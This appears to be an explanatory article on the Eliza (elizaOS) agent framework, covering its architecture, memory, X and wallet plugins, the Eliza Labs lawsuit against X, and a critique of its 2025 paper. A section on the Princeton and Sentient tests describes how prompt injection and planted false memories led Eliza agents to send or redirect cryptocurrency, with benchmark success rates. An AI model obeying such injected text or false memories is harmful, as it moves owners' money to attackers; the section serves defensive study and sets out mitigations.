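# Shaw Walters's Eliza agent framework and its 2025 technical paper

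## What Eliza is and how to build an agent with it

Eliza, also known as elizaOS, is an open-source framework for building AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions such as posting a message or sending a payment. Shaw Walters, a programmer and the founder of Eliza Labs, launched it in 2024. In January 2025, Walters and 13 co-authors described the software in a technical paper, *Eliza: A Web3 friendly AI Agent Operating System*. Web3 means applications that run on blockchains, including tokens, smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain) and decentralised exchanges, where people trade tokens without going through a company.

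A language model by itself only produces text. An agent framework supplies the code that receives a message from a platform such as Discord, gathers the information the model needs, turns the model's choice into a function call and records the outcome. Without a framework, a developer would have to write much of this code again for each new agent.

The paper argued that a new framework was needed because no existing one connected agents well to Web3 applications. Eliza uses TypeScript partly for this reason. TypeScript is JavaScript with added type checking, and JavaScript is the language of web pages, including most of those through which people use blockchain applications. Walters explained the choice differently. IQ.wiki's *Shaw Walters*, a page on a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, quotes him as saying, "I realized that intelligent agents are actually a web-based technology." elizaOS's *Shaw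 + Polygon Labs Interview* (2025), a set of notes on a January 2025 conversation, adds a practical reason: web technology reaches the largest pool of developers.

### Origins and the case for open code

Walters had a touring band and worked as a sound engineer in New York before he became a programmer, according to the notes on the *DCo Podcast* (2024). In *Eliza Labs’ Shaw on AI agents, building AI RuneScape and P(doom)*, a BlockchainGamer.biz interview that appears to date from early 2026, he says he has programmed for 15 years and traces Eliza to an attempt to build online game worlds in the browser. He joined Webaverse, one such project, which lost its treasury in a hack. He then put AI agents into 3D worlds and later worked on a game with the blockchain gaming group TreasureDAO, and Eliza grew out of this work. According to IQ.wiki, Eliza began as an example inside Magic, an earlier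 no-code framework of his. He abandoned the no-code approach, rewrote the system in TypeScript under the name VEGENT, and later renamed it Eliza.

Accounts of the launch give two dates, which refer to different events. Walters's project created its GitHub repository on 9 July 2024, and ai16z, the venture that made the code famous, launched that October. ai16z was a token and a DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, which pools money under rules that its token holders vote on), set up so that AI agents would invest the pool. According to the *DCo Podcast* notes, it first raised 420.69 SOL, the native token of the Solana blockchain.

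The project's earlier name, ai16z, was a play on a16z, the short form of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. ForkLog calls it a tribute. Walters told BlockchainGamer.biz that it started as a joke at the firm's expense, but also raised a serious question about why ordinary people cannot invest in start-ups. The firm asked for a change because the name was causing confusion, as Chris Dixon of a16z Crypto explained in Unchained's *ai16z is rebranding as elizaOS after request from venture firm a16z*. Walters announced the new name, ElizaOS, in late January 2025. It covered the code, the organisation and the token project, so older articles about "ai16z" and newer ones about "elizaOS" often concern the same software.

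The paper's argument for openness is that it gives users control, since every part of Eliza is an ordinary TypeScript program they can read and change. Walters's own reasons are partly political. In the elizaOS interview notes, he favours systems whose users own a stake in them, and advises developers to run models on their own machines first and add cloud services as needed. "We have to build the systems that we want," he said. He also had practical reasons. According to the same notes, shared code speeds up development and adoption, and Civic's podcast show notes, *Shaw Walters, ElizaOS*, mention his balance of altruistic and pragmatic reasons.

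The MIT licence supports the promise of control by letting anyone copy, alter and sell the code. But the promise doesn't extend to the model, so a developer who connects Eliza to a hosted model from OpenAI or Anthropic still sends each conversation to that company and depends on its prices and rules.

### Assembling an agent

Eliza's core is the runtime, the program that runs an agent, assembles the model's input and carries out the actions the model selects. To build an agent, a developer gives the runtime a character, a model, a database and the plugins the job requires.

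The character file sets an agent's name, background, style and knowledge, and in many versions its model and connections too. In early 2025 it was usually written in JSON, a plain text format for structured data, and the developer passed the file's location to the start command. Developers can also define the character directly in the code. The example below follows the interface in *Core Runtime*, a page of elizaOS's official documentation, and creates an agent called Marlow that manages a small wallet. A wallet is software that holds the private keys needed to authorise blockchain transactions.

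```typescript
import { ElizaOS } from "@elizaos/core";

const marlow = {
  name: "Marlow",
  bio: ["Looks after a small Solana wallet for one owner."],
  system: "Answer briefly. Ask when an amount or token is unclear.",
  knowledge: ["The owner counts savings in USDC."],
};

const eliza = new ElizaOS();
await eliza.addAgents([{
  character: marlow,
  plugins: ["@elizaos/plugin-sql", "@elizaos/plugin-openai"],
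}]);
await eliza.startAgents();
```

The model receives everything in the character as text. The `system` line contains an instruction for Marlow to check unclear amounts, and the model will probably comply, but no code enforces it. A limit that must hold, such as a maximum payment, should be enforced in the program's code.

Developers choose a model by adding the plugin for it. The OpenAI plugin requires an API key (a password for the model service), which the developer puts in a settings file named `.env`. Other plugins connect the agent to Anthropic, Google or a model on the developer's own computer. Each plugin registers with the runtime as a handler for certain kinds of work, such as writing long text or converting text to numbers for search, so the rest of the agent's code can stay the same when the model changes.

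`plugin-sql` provides the database. In March 2026, the README in elizaOS's code repository listed two options: Postgres, a full database server, and PGLite, a small version of Postgres that needs no separate server. PGLite is enough for a trial. The official documentation also lists SQLite, another small database, so a builder may need to check whether the installed version supports PGLite or SQLite.

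Developers can generate a project with a command-line tool, which needs Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript. According to a later README from 2026, elizaOS also requires Node.js 24 or newer and, on Windows, the Windows Subsystem for Linux. The command `elizaos create my-first-agent --template project` creates a workspace with a web interface and default plugins, and `bun run dev` starts it.

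So far Marlow can talk and remember. To do more it needs another plugin, a package that adds some mix of four things to an agent:

- Actions are named operations that the agent can perform, such as swapping one token for another.
- Providers feed the model current information, such as the time or a wallet balance.
- Evaluators examine a conversation and extract facts or progress towards goals for the agent to keep.
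- Services do background work, such as holding open a connection to Discord.

elizaOS's *Architecture* page boils a plugin down to a list of what an agent can do, see and connect to. The order in which plugins load matters. The runtime starts with databases, then model providers, then core plugins and extra features, and leaves platforms such as Discord until last. An agent that connected to Discord first could receive a message before it had anywhere to store it.

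### One request through the system

Suppose Marlow also has a Solana plugin, and its owner writes "swap 1 SOL for USDC". USDC is a token whose issuer keeps it worth one US dollar. The elizaOS documentation divides message handling into seven steps, from receipt to response, and the request goes through all of them.

The message arrives through a connector, the code that links an agent to a platform such as X, Discord or Telegram. The 2025 paper calls this a client. The runtime checks the message and immediately stores it as a memory, labelled with its author and conversation.

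Next the runtime builds what the documentation calls state, the background the model uses to interpret the request. It retrieves recent messages, 32 by default. The sample code in elizaOS's *Memory and State* drops messages once they exceed about 4,000 tokens (here, the word fragments that models process). The runtime then calls the providers. A wallet provider might report a balance of 2.4 SOL, and a price provider the current exchange rate. The runtime keeps the results both as structured data for other code and as a block of text for the model.

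The runtime caches the composed state for each message, so a second request for the same message's state can return an old wallet balance even if a swap has since changed it. Developers can mark a provider as `dynamic` to make the runtime fetch its data anew at each use, which suits a wallet balance. Either way, an action that spends money should read the balance again just before spending.

The model now sees the owner's request, the recent conversation, the provider text and the available actions. If it works properly, it answers with the name of the action to run, such as `EXECUTE_SWAP`, the paper's example. The runtime compares the answer with that name and with a list of alternatives that the action's author has supplied, perhaps `SWAP_TOKENS` or `TRADE_TOKENS`, because models do not reliably reproduce an exact label.

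Before an action runs, it must pass its own validation function, which takes the runtime and the message and returns true or false. For a swap, the function could check that a wallet exists and that the message names two tokens the plugin supports. The paper's example also applies a numerical trust score and allows the trade only if the score clears a threshold. Trust scores suit the investment project Eliza served at the time. Walters told BlockchainGamer.biz that ai16z led the team to build agents that invest based on community sentiment, and such agents need a way to decide whose sentiment to count.

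The code printed in the paper is a sketch that shows how an action is structured and where a safety check goes. It is not safe to use with real money as it stands. A working swap has to extract the amount and the two tokens from the message, get a quote from an exchange, reject the quote if the price has moved too far, have the wallet sign the transaction, and wait for the blockchain to confirm it. The sketch also predates version 1 of the framework, which changed what an action must return.

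According to elizaOS's *Migration* guide, in version 1 the action's main function (its handler) receives a callback that it can use to send a progress note such as "Requesting a quote". When the handler finishes, it returns a result with a mandatory `success` field, text for the user and any data that a later action might need. The plugin's developer decides when `success` is true. If the handler sets it as soon as it submits the transaction, Marlow may report to its owner that a swap went through even though the blockchain rejected it.

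The agent replies to the owner, and evaluators review the exchange. The documentation is inconsistent about the order. Its numbered steps put evaluation before the response, but a diagram on the same page puts the response first. The agent learns during evaluation. For example, an evaluator might store a fact with the subject "user", the relation "prefers to hold" and the object "USDC", along with a confidence of 0.8 and the ID of the source message. That fact can come up again in a conversation weeks later, even if it is wrong because the owner wanted USDC only once, to pay a bill.

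The quality of an Eliza agent's decisions depends on the model. "It was never a framework problem," Walters told BlockchainGamer.biz, blaming weak models for the trouble with agents in earlier years. He argued that models have seen almost no training data for trading and that "they're really bad at it". Eliza can carry out a swap that an owner has spelled out, including the amount and tokens, but an agent that picks its own trades relies on the model's trading judgment, which Walters considers poor.

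### How memory works

Memory in Eliza consists of stored messages, facts and documents from which the runtime retrieves context for the model. elizaOS's *Memory & State* documentation lists other types, including goals, scheduled tasks, relationships between people and records of past actions. Each memory holds its content, the time and a set of labels. In the current design, the labels identify an entity (the person or agent who produced the memory), a room (one conversation, such as a Discord channel) and often a world (the wider setting, such as a Discord server).

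The simplest way to retrieve memories is by date. To find older material that bears on the subject at hand, the runtime searches by meaning. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Sell my Solana for dollars" and "swap SOL to USDC" have hardly a word in common, but their embeddings should lie close together. The documentation's sample code measures closeness by cosine similarity, which for two lists *a* and *b* is

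cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to see how it works. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) the top line is 12 − 12, and the similarity is 0. A search returns the stored texts that score above a threshold. In the reference pages at Mintlify, a documentation host, the default threshold is 0.7 and the default limit is ten results. A higher threshold misses relevant memories and a lower one lets in stray ones, and the right value depends on the embedding model, so a builder has to test it.

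Documents go through the same process in pieces. When a developer stores a manual, the runtime splits it into fragments and makes an embedding for each, so a question retrieves only the relevant paragraph.

The labels on an agent's memories determine whether it can use one conversation in another. A search limited to a room finds only what people said in that room, but a search by person, with no room given, finds what that person wrote in any conversation. Mintlify's *Memory and State* shows a document stored with the scope "shared" and the agent's own identifier in place of a room, which makes it available in all the agent's conversations. The elizaOS documentation also outlines memory spaces that several agents share, with separate permissions to read, write and delete.

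Mintlify marks the room as required in a similarity search, while elizaOS marks it as optional. If it is optional and a developer leaves it out, an agent that serves two customers could answer one with something the other said in private. It is safer to pass the room every time and check how the installed version behaves. Shared memory also lets an attacker plant false content in one conversation that influences the agent in another.

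The sample clean-up code in elizaOS deletes messages after 30 days and keeps at most 1,000 facts per room, ranked by confidence divided by age. The formula strongly favours recent facts. A day-old fact with a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.3, so it outranks a ten-day-old fact with a confidence of 0.95, which scores 0.095. This hardly matters for a chatbot, but an agent that handles payments should keep its transaction records where the clean-up code won't delete them.

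### From clients and adapters to an operating system

Tutorials from early 2025 describe an older design with four main parts: adapters, which linked the runtime to a database; characters; clients, which linked it to platforms; and plugins, which handled the rest. To put an agent on X, a developer changed `"clients": []` to `"clients": ["twitter"]` in the character file, according to the elizaOS README from that time. The elizaOS documentation for version 0.25.9 still lists clients as a separate core component.

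Version 1 folded most of this into plugins. Platform connections became services, and the database moved into `plugin-sql`, which the developers rewrote in June 2025 so that other plugins could bring their own database tables, according to an update from elizaOS (2025). The main changes for someone with old code to convert are these:

| Part of the system | Version 0.x | Version 1.x |
|---|---|---|
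| Core package | `@ai16z/eliza` | `@elizaos/core` |
| Link to a platform | Client | Service, usually inside a plugin |
| People and conversations | Users and participants | Entities, rooms and worlds |
| Result of an action | Free-form reply | Structured result with a `success` field |
| Call to a model | `generateText()` | `runtime.useModel()` |
| State for the model | Composed as a whole | Code can request selected parts |

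Evaluators kept their basic structure. The new arrangement is more uniform because an agent gains a chat platform, a database or a trading function in the same way. But developers had to convert every plugin written for version 0.x, and the elizaOS guide to doing so has twelve steps before its advanced topics.

In 2026 the project expanded beyond a framework. The March README listed Python and Rust versions of the core alongside the TypeScript one, and Walters said in the BlockchainGamer.biz interview that there were more than 250 plugins. He had also changed his mind about the audience, and now thought people wanted agents to help with basic things and give them their time back. By August the elizaOS README described an "agentic operating system" with an Eliza app for web, desktop and mobile as its front end. Depending on the device and the user's permissions, the app handles calendars,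 reminders, inboxes, browser automation and wallet operations, which require approval.

Two additions have opposite effects on the old promise of user control. Eliza Cloud is an optional hosted service for accounts, models and deployment. Eliza-1 is a set of models that run on the user's own device, built on Google's Gemma 4 in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Once the files are downloaded, some functions work offline on suitable hardware. This is closer to what Walters recommended in January 2025 than most agents of that year were, since they typically used a model rented from a large company.

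"Operating system" is a figure of speech in the paper's title, but a separate repository now holds versions of Linux and Android that boot a whole device as elizaOS. One of the Linux versions runs from a USB stick and is based on Tails, a Linux system designed for privacy. NubsCarson (2026), a contributor, submitted it in May with a document describing what it still lacked before it would be ready for production.

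## Connecting an agent to social media and a crypto wallet

An Eliza agent can post on X or send a payment only if its operator, the person or company running it, provides credentials. The agent needs a login or a set of keys for X, and for a wallet it needs the private key that controls the money. How much access the operator gives depends on the connector or plugin, and for X this has changed a good deal since 2024.

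### Signing in to X

The first connector logged in the way a person does. It used agent-twitter-client, a code library that Walters's project adapted from a scraper, a program that reads a website without using its API (the official interface for software). According to the library's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *agent-twitter-client*, an index page from late 2024, the operator supplied the account's username, password and email address, and most functions needed no API key. After the first login, the program saved the session's cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, and reused them.

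The guide *eliza developer guide how to setup twitter cookies authentication*, from the hosting provider Phala Network, also has operators enter the account's two-factor secret, which an authenticator app uses to generate login codes. Anyone with both the password and this secret can log in as the owner and lock the owner out. Developers who used this method didn't have to apply to X for access, but they had to keep the credentials for the whole account in a settings file.

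The newer connector uses the official API. elizaOS's *Developer Guide* tells the operator to apply for a developer account, create an app, set its permission to "Read and write" and copy four values into the `.env` file. Two of them identify the app, and the other two let it act for the account. All four must be credentials for OAuth 1.0a, an older standard for granting access without sharing a password, because the connector doesn't accept OAuth 2.0 credentials. An operator who changes the permission later has to generate new tokens. The operator can revoke a token without changing the password, which is an advantage over the first method.

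By default, the connector doesn't post, like or repost, but it does watch the timeline and answer mentions and replies, up to ten interactions per run. The account may therefore still reply to strangers when `TWITTER_POST_ENABLE` is `false`. Setting `TWITTER_DRY_RUN` to `true` makes the connector simulate its posts.

When the connector picks posts from the timeline to answer, it scores each one from 0 to 10 for its author, its freshness and its relevance, and by default combines the three as

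score = 3 × author + 2 × freshness + 5 × relevance

An unremarkable account starts with 5 points for its author, so its brand-new and fully relevant post scores 15 + 20 + 50, or 85 out of 100. Obscure accounts can therefore get their text in front of the model quite easily.

The documentation is inconsistent here too. The *Developer Guide* shows one agent running two X accounts, while another set of elizaOS pages describes a limit of one per agent. Those pages also list the X connector as a separate package rather than a bundled plugin, so builders should check what their installed version includes.

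### The dispute with X

An agent can post only as long as the platform allows it, whichever way it signs in. In June 2025, X suspended the accounts of Eliza Labs and Walters. In the same round of suspensions, X also removed Pump.fun, a site for launching memecoins (joke tokens), and trading tools such as GMGN and BullX, according to The Defiant's *X Suspends Dozens of Memecoin Accounts, Including Pumpfun’s*. X gave no reason and did not answer the publication's questions. Some people in crypto guessed that the accounts had broken X's API rules.

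Eliza Labs and Walters sued X Corp. in federal court in San Francisco on 27 August. They alleged that X had approached them in 2024 to discuss agents and that they had shared detailed plans, according to RTÉ's *Musk's X hit with antitrust lawsuit by software startup Eliza Labs*. They also alleged that in the weeks before the suspensions, X pressed them to buy an enterprise licence for $50,000 a month, or $600,000 a year, according to the complaint as quoted in The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025). They said they had declined to pay.

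X also sent Eliza Labs a cease-and-desist demand, which suggests that X objected to something specific the company had done. The plaintiffs said that they complied and that X still refused to restore the accounts. Walters said in a statement in The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's X* that X had asked for documentation and implementation details in return for reinstatement. "And then they ghosted us," he said. The plaintiffs alleged that X used these talks to gather information for rival products, and pointed to Ani, a companion chatbot that X's sister company xAI released in July.

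The claims covered antitrust law, misrepresentation and unfair business practices. The plaintiffs defined the market narrowly as "short form public posting" and considered Bluesky and Threads too small to compete in it (Agraz, 2025, *Eliza Labs Sues X Corp, Alleging Fraud and Antitrust Violations*). They wanted their accounts back and triple damages. They also argued that Section 230, a US law that generally shields platforms from suits over moderation, didn't cover suspensions meant to remove a competitor.

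X did not immediately comment on the suit. In October it asked the court to move the case to the Northern District of Texas, arguing that its terms of service required all claims to be heard there, according to MLex's *X seeks transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) dates the clause to November 2024, after X had moved its headquarters to Texas. The California judge granted the transfer because the plaintiffs had not shown the "grave inconvenience" that would override the clause, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025).

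Eliza Labs continued to contest the move and in November filed a new complaint that also named xAI, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs filed second amended US antitrust complaint against X Corp., xAI* (2025). MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* reports that Eliza Labs and X then agreed to drop all claims. In late December the Texas court granted Eliza Labs' own motion to dismiss its claims with prejudice, which prevents the company from bringing them again but does not settle whether the allegations were true. MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) does not report any settlement terms or whether X restored the accounts.

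Whichever side was right, the case shows that operators can keep and copy Eliza's code under its licence but can't copy an account's followers or its right to post. They can limit what they would lose in a suspension by also running the same agent on Discord or Telegram and keeping a separate record of its posts. An agent whose audience is on X still depends on X's rules and prices, and an operator who wants to fight a suspension may have to do so in Texas.

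### Wallet plugins and private keys

No company can suspend a wallet in the way X suspended those accounts, but no company can reverse a mistaken payment either.

The operator gives a wallet plugin the private key through the agent's settings. The plugin works out the wallet's public address from the key and adds a balance provider and payment actions. For a transfer, as for Marlow's swap, the plugin takes the details from the conversation, usually with the model's help, then signs the transaction and sends it to the network. The network checks the signature and the balance but can't check whether the owner wanted the payment.

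*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that Eliza keeps the wallet's key out of the text that the model receives. The model therefore can't leak the key, but it still controls when the payment action runs, so an attacker who can mislead the model doesn't need the key to move funds.

A trusted execution environment keeps a cloud company's staff and other software on the same machine from reading the key while the agent runs. It is a part of a computer that the processor isolates and whose memory it encrypts. It can also issue a signed record of which program is running inside, so an outsider can check that nobody has swapped the code. Phala Network runs Eliza agents in virtual machines of this type. But if someone tricks the model into paying a stranger, the agent will still sign the payment.

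### The Princeton and Sentient tests

In early 2025, Patlan and colleagues at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, an open-source AI organisation, showed that prompt injection could make an Eliza agent send cryptocurrency. In prompt injection, a model wrongly treats an outsider's text as an instruction. The researchers gave the agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet. A message from an outsider led it to send 0.001 ETH on a test network, and then the same amount of real currency, worth about two dollars at the time.

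The researchers stopped this simple case by changing the X plugin to mark outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. However, if the owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel, none of the prompt-based defences they tried on X blocked the malicious request. Eliza had put the earlier payment into the model's context, and the new request looked like another payment of the same kind.

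The researchers describe the context at time *t* as

*c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ)

where *p* is the user's request, *d* is data from outside, *k* is fixed knowledge and *h* is the history of past interactions. Marking outside text protects *d*. Memory injection places false or malicious content in *h*, which the model takes for a record of its own past. It is harder to contain, because the history carries over from one conversation to the next.

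In the researchers' demonstration, again on a test network, the agent used one memory for both Discord and X, so false history entered through Discord later caused it to redirect payments requested on X. The person on X had asked for an ordinary transfer and had no reason to suspect anything. In another experiment, the researchers altered the stored memory directly. That requires access to the database, so an operator who keeps it with an outside host also depends on that host's security.

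The researchers built a benchmark, CrAIBench, to measure how often such attacks work. It has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 injections, 390 of them in trading. The tasks include transfers, trades and votes in DAOs, and many require the agent to read a file or look up a price before it acts. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 under three sets of standing instructions, one of which required the model to get the user's confirmation before any financial transaction.

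Prompt injection almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, while memory injection succeeded 55.1% of the time against the strongest reasoning model in the test. The setup, if anything, favoured prompt injection, because the researchers gave it the most persuasive framing known from earlier work but introduced the false memories with a neutral phrase.

The 55.1% figure applies only when an attacker has already stored the false memory and the agent has retrieved it, because the benchmark inserts the memory straight into the model's input. Either step could fail in a real deployment, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that a stranger could rob a given agent.

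Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, worked much better than instructions in the prompt. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with memory attacks added and 3,000 harmless requests. They tested it on 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks. The attackers' success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. The model did what the user wanted despite the attack in 85.1% of cases, up from 44.6%. Prompt-based defences stopped only around 30% of the attacks on the same model.

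The result is strong, but the test was narrow. Each task took one step, and an attacker who knew about the training might find an approach it didn't cover. Many developers also rent a hosted model that they can't retrain this way.

The models in the study are now old, and the version of Eliza predates version 1. The stronger models resisted both kinds of attack better, so a 2026 model would probably do better still. Eliza has also changed, and by August 2026 its own app required approval for wallet operations. A builder should look for newer tests and repeat them with the exact model, plugins and version the agent will use.

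ChatGPT has had this weakness too. Goodin (2025) recalls in the Ars Technica article *New attack can steal cryptocurrency by planting false memories in AI chatbots* that the researcher Johann Rehberger planted false memories in ChatGPT that made it send an attacker everything a user typed. OpenAI issued a partial fix.

Walters told Goodin that an agent in effect replaces the buttons on a web page. He argued that an agent's developer must control what the agent can call, just as a web developer wouldn't give visitors a button that runs malicious code. Patlan replied that restricting who can make a payment doesn't stop the attack, because the false memory can change the recipient when an authorised person asks for a transfer.

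Walters's advice deals with the first attack, because a stranger's message on X can't trigger a payment if only the owner can. But Patlan is right that the owner could still trigger a payment to the wrong person, so the software must also check where the money is going.

### What an operator can restrict

The safest option is read-only access. A plugin that has only the wallet's public address can report balances and incoming payments, and it holds no key for an attacker to exploit. Marlow, the example agent, could still warn its owner that the USDC was running low, but it couldn't swap anything, so this setup wouldn't suit an owner who wants automatic trading.

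For an agent that must spend, a basic check in code looks like this:

```typescript
const mayPay = (to: string, amount: bigint) =>
  approvedRecipients.has(to) &&
  amount <= maxPayment &&
  spentToday + amount <= maxPerDay;
```

The check should run on the address and amount in the finished transaction, just before the wallet signs it. Checking the owner's message is not enough, because the message can contain the right address and the agent can still use a different one because of a false memory. The limits and the list of recipients should also be stored outside the agent's memory, where none of its actions can change them.

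Spending limits reduce losses but do not prevent them. With a cap of $20 per payment and $50 per day, an attacker could still take $50 every day until somebody noticed. Keeping little money in the wallet has a similar effect, but the owner has to top it up often. Either measure will also block some large payments that the owner wants to make.

A list of approved recipients stops a redirected payment unless the attacker gets an address onto the list. Patlan and colleagues point out that the list is inconvenient for anyone who often pays new addresses, and that an attacker may trick the owner into adding one. The list also does little to protect a trading agent, which can lose money through a legitimate exchange. An attacker could use many fake accounts to promote a token, wait for the agent to buy it, and then sell. The operator can also restrict the agent to certain tokens, but then it will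 miss new ones its owner might want.

Human confirmation works best outside the conversation, such as in a phone notification that shows the actual recipient and amount. Telling the model to ask first is much weaker, and in CrAIBench subtle false memories often got past that instruction. Patlan and colleagues treat manual confirmation as a last resort because it gives up so much of the automation. An operator could require it only for large payments and new recipients. That would also mean fewer requests, which matters because an owner who gets twenty a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

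Separate memories can stop information from passing from Discord to X. A developer can limit each memory search to one room, or run two agents: a public one that posts and has no wallet key, and a private one that has the wallet and takes messages only from its owner. With two agents, the public one can't use anything the owner has told the private one, and the operator has to maintain two programs. The private agent also needs protection from the web pages and token descriptions it reads, since an outsider can put instructions in those too.

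## Checking the claims of the January 2025 paper

Walters and his co-authors posted the paper online on 12 January 2025 and revised it on 24 January. It is a system description in which they explain Eliza's design, print some of its code and argue for its merits. Readers can confirm that the code is open, but the paper offers little evidence for its claims that Eliza came first, beats its rivals and performs well.

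The title page of elizaOS's paper lists 13 people, six of them at Eliza Labs. One of the other seven was at MIT, and the rest worked for companies such as Heurist AI, GoPlus and Zero Gravity Labs. elizaOS's online record for the paper adds a fourteenth author, Amie Chow. Most of these authors stood to gain if Eliza did well, so their comparisons with other frameworks need a method that outsiders can check.

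### The design principles

The paper sets out three principles. "Put Web3 Developers First" means using TypeScript and keeping interfaces simple, ideally with one standard way to do each thing. "Plugable Modular Design" (the paper's spelling) separates the runtime from the parts developers add, so they can extend an agent without knowing how the runtime works. "Roughness is better" means preferring a simple, slightly incomplete design to a complete one that is hard to maintain.

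Eliza's code partly supports the paper's claim that the design is modular. A developer can register a new action or provider in one line of code, but plugins still depend on the runtime's design, as the conversion to version 1 showed.

The preference for roughness suits a young project in a fast-moving field, but it is risky for software that handles money. Walters and his co-authors warn that actions can have financial consequences and need robust validation and error handling. They don't say which parts of Eliza they left rough, so a builder should assume that the checks on payments are incomplete.

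The January 2025 paper calls the deployment of blockchain applications "effortless" and describes the tools as suitable even for junior developers, but it reports no user study or set-up times. Its own Solana example requires a wallet address, a limit on price movement, the address of a server that connects to the blockchain, and API keys for two outside data services. This would be routine for an experienced blockchain developer but probably not for a beginner.

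### Whether Eliza came first

The paper calls Eliza the first open-source framework of its kind that is "web3-friendly". It names five open-source rivals (RIG, G.A.M.E, ZerePy, Heurist and REI) but gives no release date for any of them. Eliza's repository dates from July 2024. To test the claim, a reader would need to know whether any of the five had public code that could use a blockchain before then.

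The answer also depends on the meaning of "web3-friendly", which Walters and his co-authors don't define. It could mean anything from a wallet add-on to a framework designed around blockchains. They classify G.A.M.E as open source and "Virtual" as closed. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes GAME as the decision-making engine of Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching agents with their own tokens. The two entries therefore seem to be parts of one system, and whether it counts as an open-source rival depends on which part is considered.

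Yu and colleagues date the launch of Virtuals' agent tokens to October 2024, three months after Eliza's repository appeared. That fits the claim, but the date of a token launch doesn't show when Virtuals released its framework. The paper doesn't establish that Eliza was first, though it may well have been.

### The feature table and the survey

The paper's feature table compares Eliza with three general frameworks, LangGraph, AutoGPT and CAMEL. Eliza gets a tick for all five yes-or-no features: support for several agents, social media, Web3, human involvement and "Github Trending". The last refers to GitHub's list of projects attracting attention, and a project can drop off that list without any change to its code.

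In the paper's comparison table, AutoGPT has a tick for everything except Web3, so the table mainly shows that Eliza supports blockchains and three frameworks built for other purposes don't. It also lists Eliza as having both manual and automatic workflows, although the paper's limitations section lists the lack of an explicit workflow system. "Workflow" may mean different things in the two places, but the paper doesn't define it in either.

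A second comparison covers blockchain frameworks, which are closer rivals to Eliza. Walters and his co-authors asked more than 50 AI researchers and senior blockchain developers to rate each framework from 0 to 10. They report that Eliza scored highest on model providers, compatibility with different blockchains, functionality and social media.

Walters and his co-authors rightly call the ratings subjective. But they don't say how they chose the respondents, whether any worked for Eliza Labs or its partners, what the questions were, or whether each person had used every framework. If most respondents were Eliza developers, they may have rated the other frameworks by reputation. The paper also doesn't report how much the respondents disagreed.

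One co-author of the Eliza paper, Frank He, worked for Heurist AI, whose framework was among those rated. He had reasons to favour both Heurist and Eliza, which could have biased the survey in either direction. The title page lists his affiliation, but the description of the survey doesn't mention the conflict.

Much of this could have been counted instead, by listing the model providers, blockchains and social platforms that each framework supported on a given day. Other people could then check the list. Functionality is harder to count, but it could be tested by giving every framework the same tasks with the same model.

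### The GAIA result

The strongest evidence in the paper is a score on GAIA, an outside benchmark. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 practical questions that are simple for people but took the AI assistants of the time several steps. For one easy question, an assistant has to find a clinical trial on acne on a US government website and report how many people enrolled. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. Level 2 questions usually take five to ten steps and more than one tool, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. Each question has one short answer, and the people who checked the questions got 92% right.

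Walters and his co-authors gave each question to three identical agents and had them vote. *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had used the same method, in which several agents answer separately and the model is then prompted for the answer that most of them support. The table shows the results in percent. The last column is recalculated by weighting each level by its number of questions.

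| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average in the paper | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.68 | 1.89 | 0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| AutoGPT | 15.05 | 0.63 | 0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| GPTSwarm | 30.56 | 20.93 | 3.85 | 18.45 | 21.2 |
| Eliza | 32.21 | 21.70 | 4.36 | 19.42 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.78 | 27.04 | 14.58 | 29 | 29.0 |
| Langfun | 58.06 | 51.57 | 25 | 49.33 | 49.3 |

#### Two kinds of average

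The paper's averages for Eliza and GPTSwarm are not comparable with the other four. Eliza's 19.42% is the plain mean of its three levels:

(32.21 + 21.70 + 4.36) / 3 = 19.42

A plain mean gives the few Level 3 questions as much influence as the many Level 2 questions. The other four averages are shares of all questions answered correctly. GPT-4o's scores, for instance, correspond to 37 right answers out of 93, 43 out of 159 and 7 out of 48, which makes 87 out of 300, or 29%. The same calculation for Eliza gives

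(93 × 32.21 + 159 × 21.70 + 48 × 4.36) / 300 = 22.2

The plain mean understated Eliza's score, but correcting it doesn't change the ranking. The inconsistency probably started with the GPTSwarm paper, where Zhuge and colleagues reported the same plain mean of 18.45% for their own system alongside weighted averages for most of the others. Walters and his co-authors apparently copied that figure and then averaged Eliza's scores in the same way.

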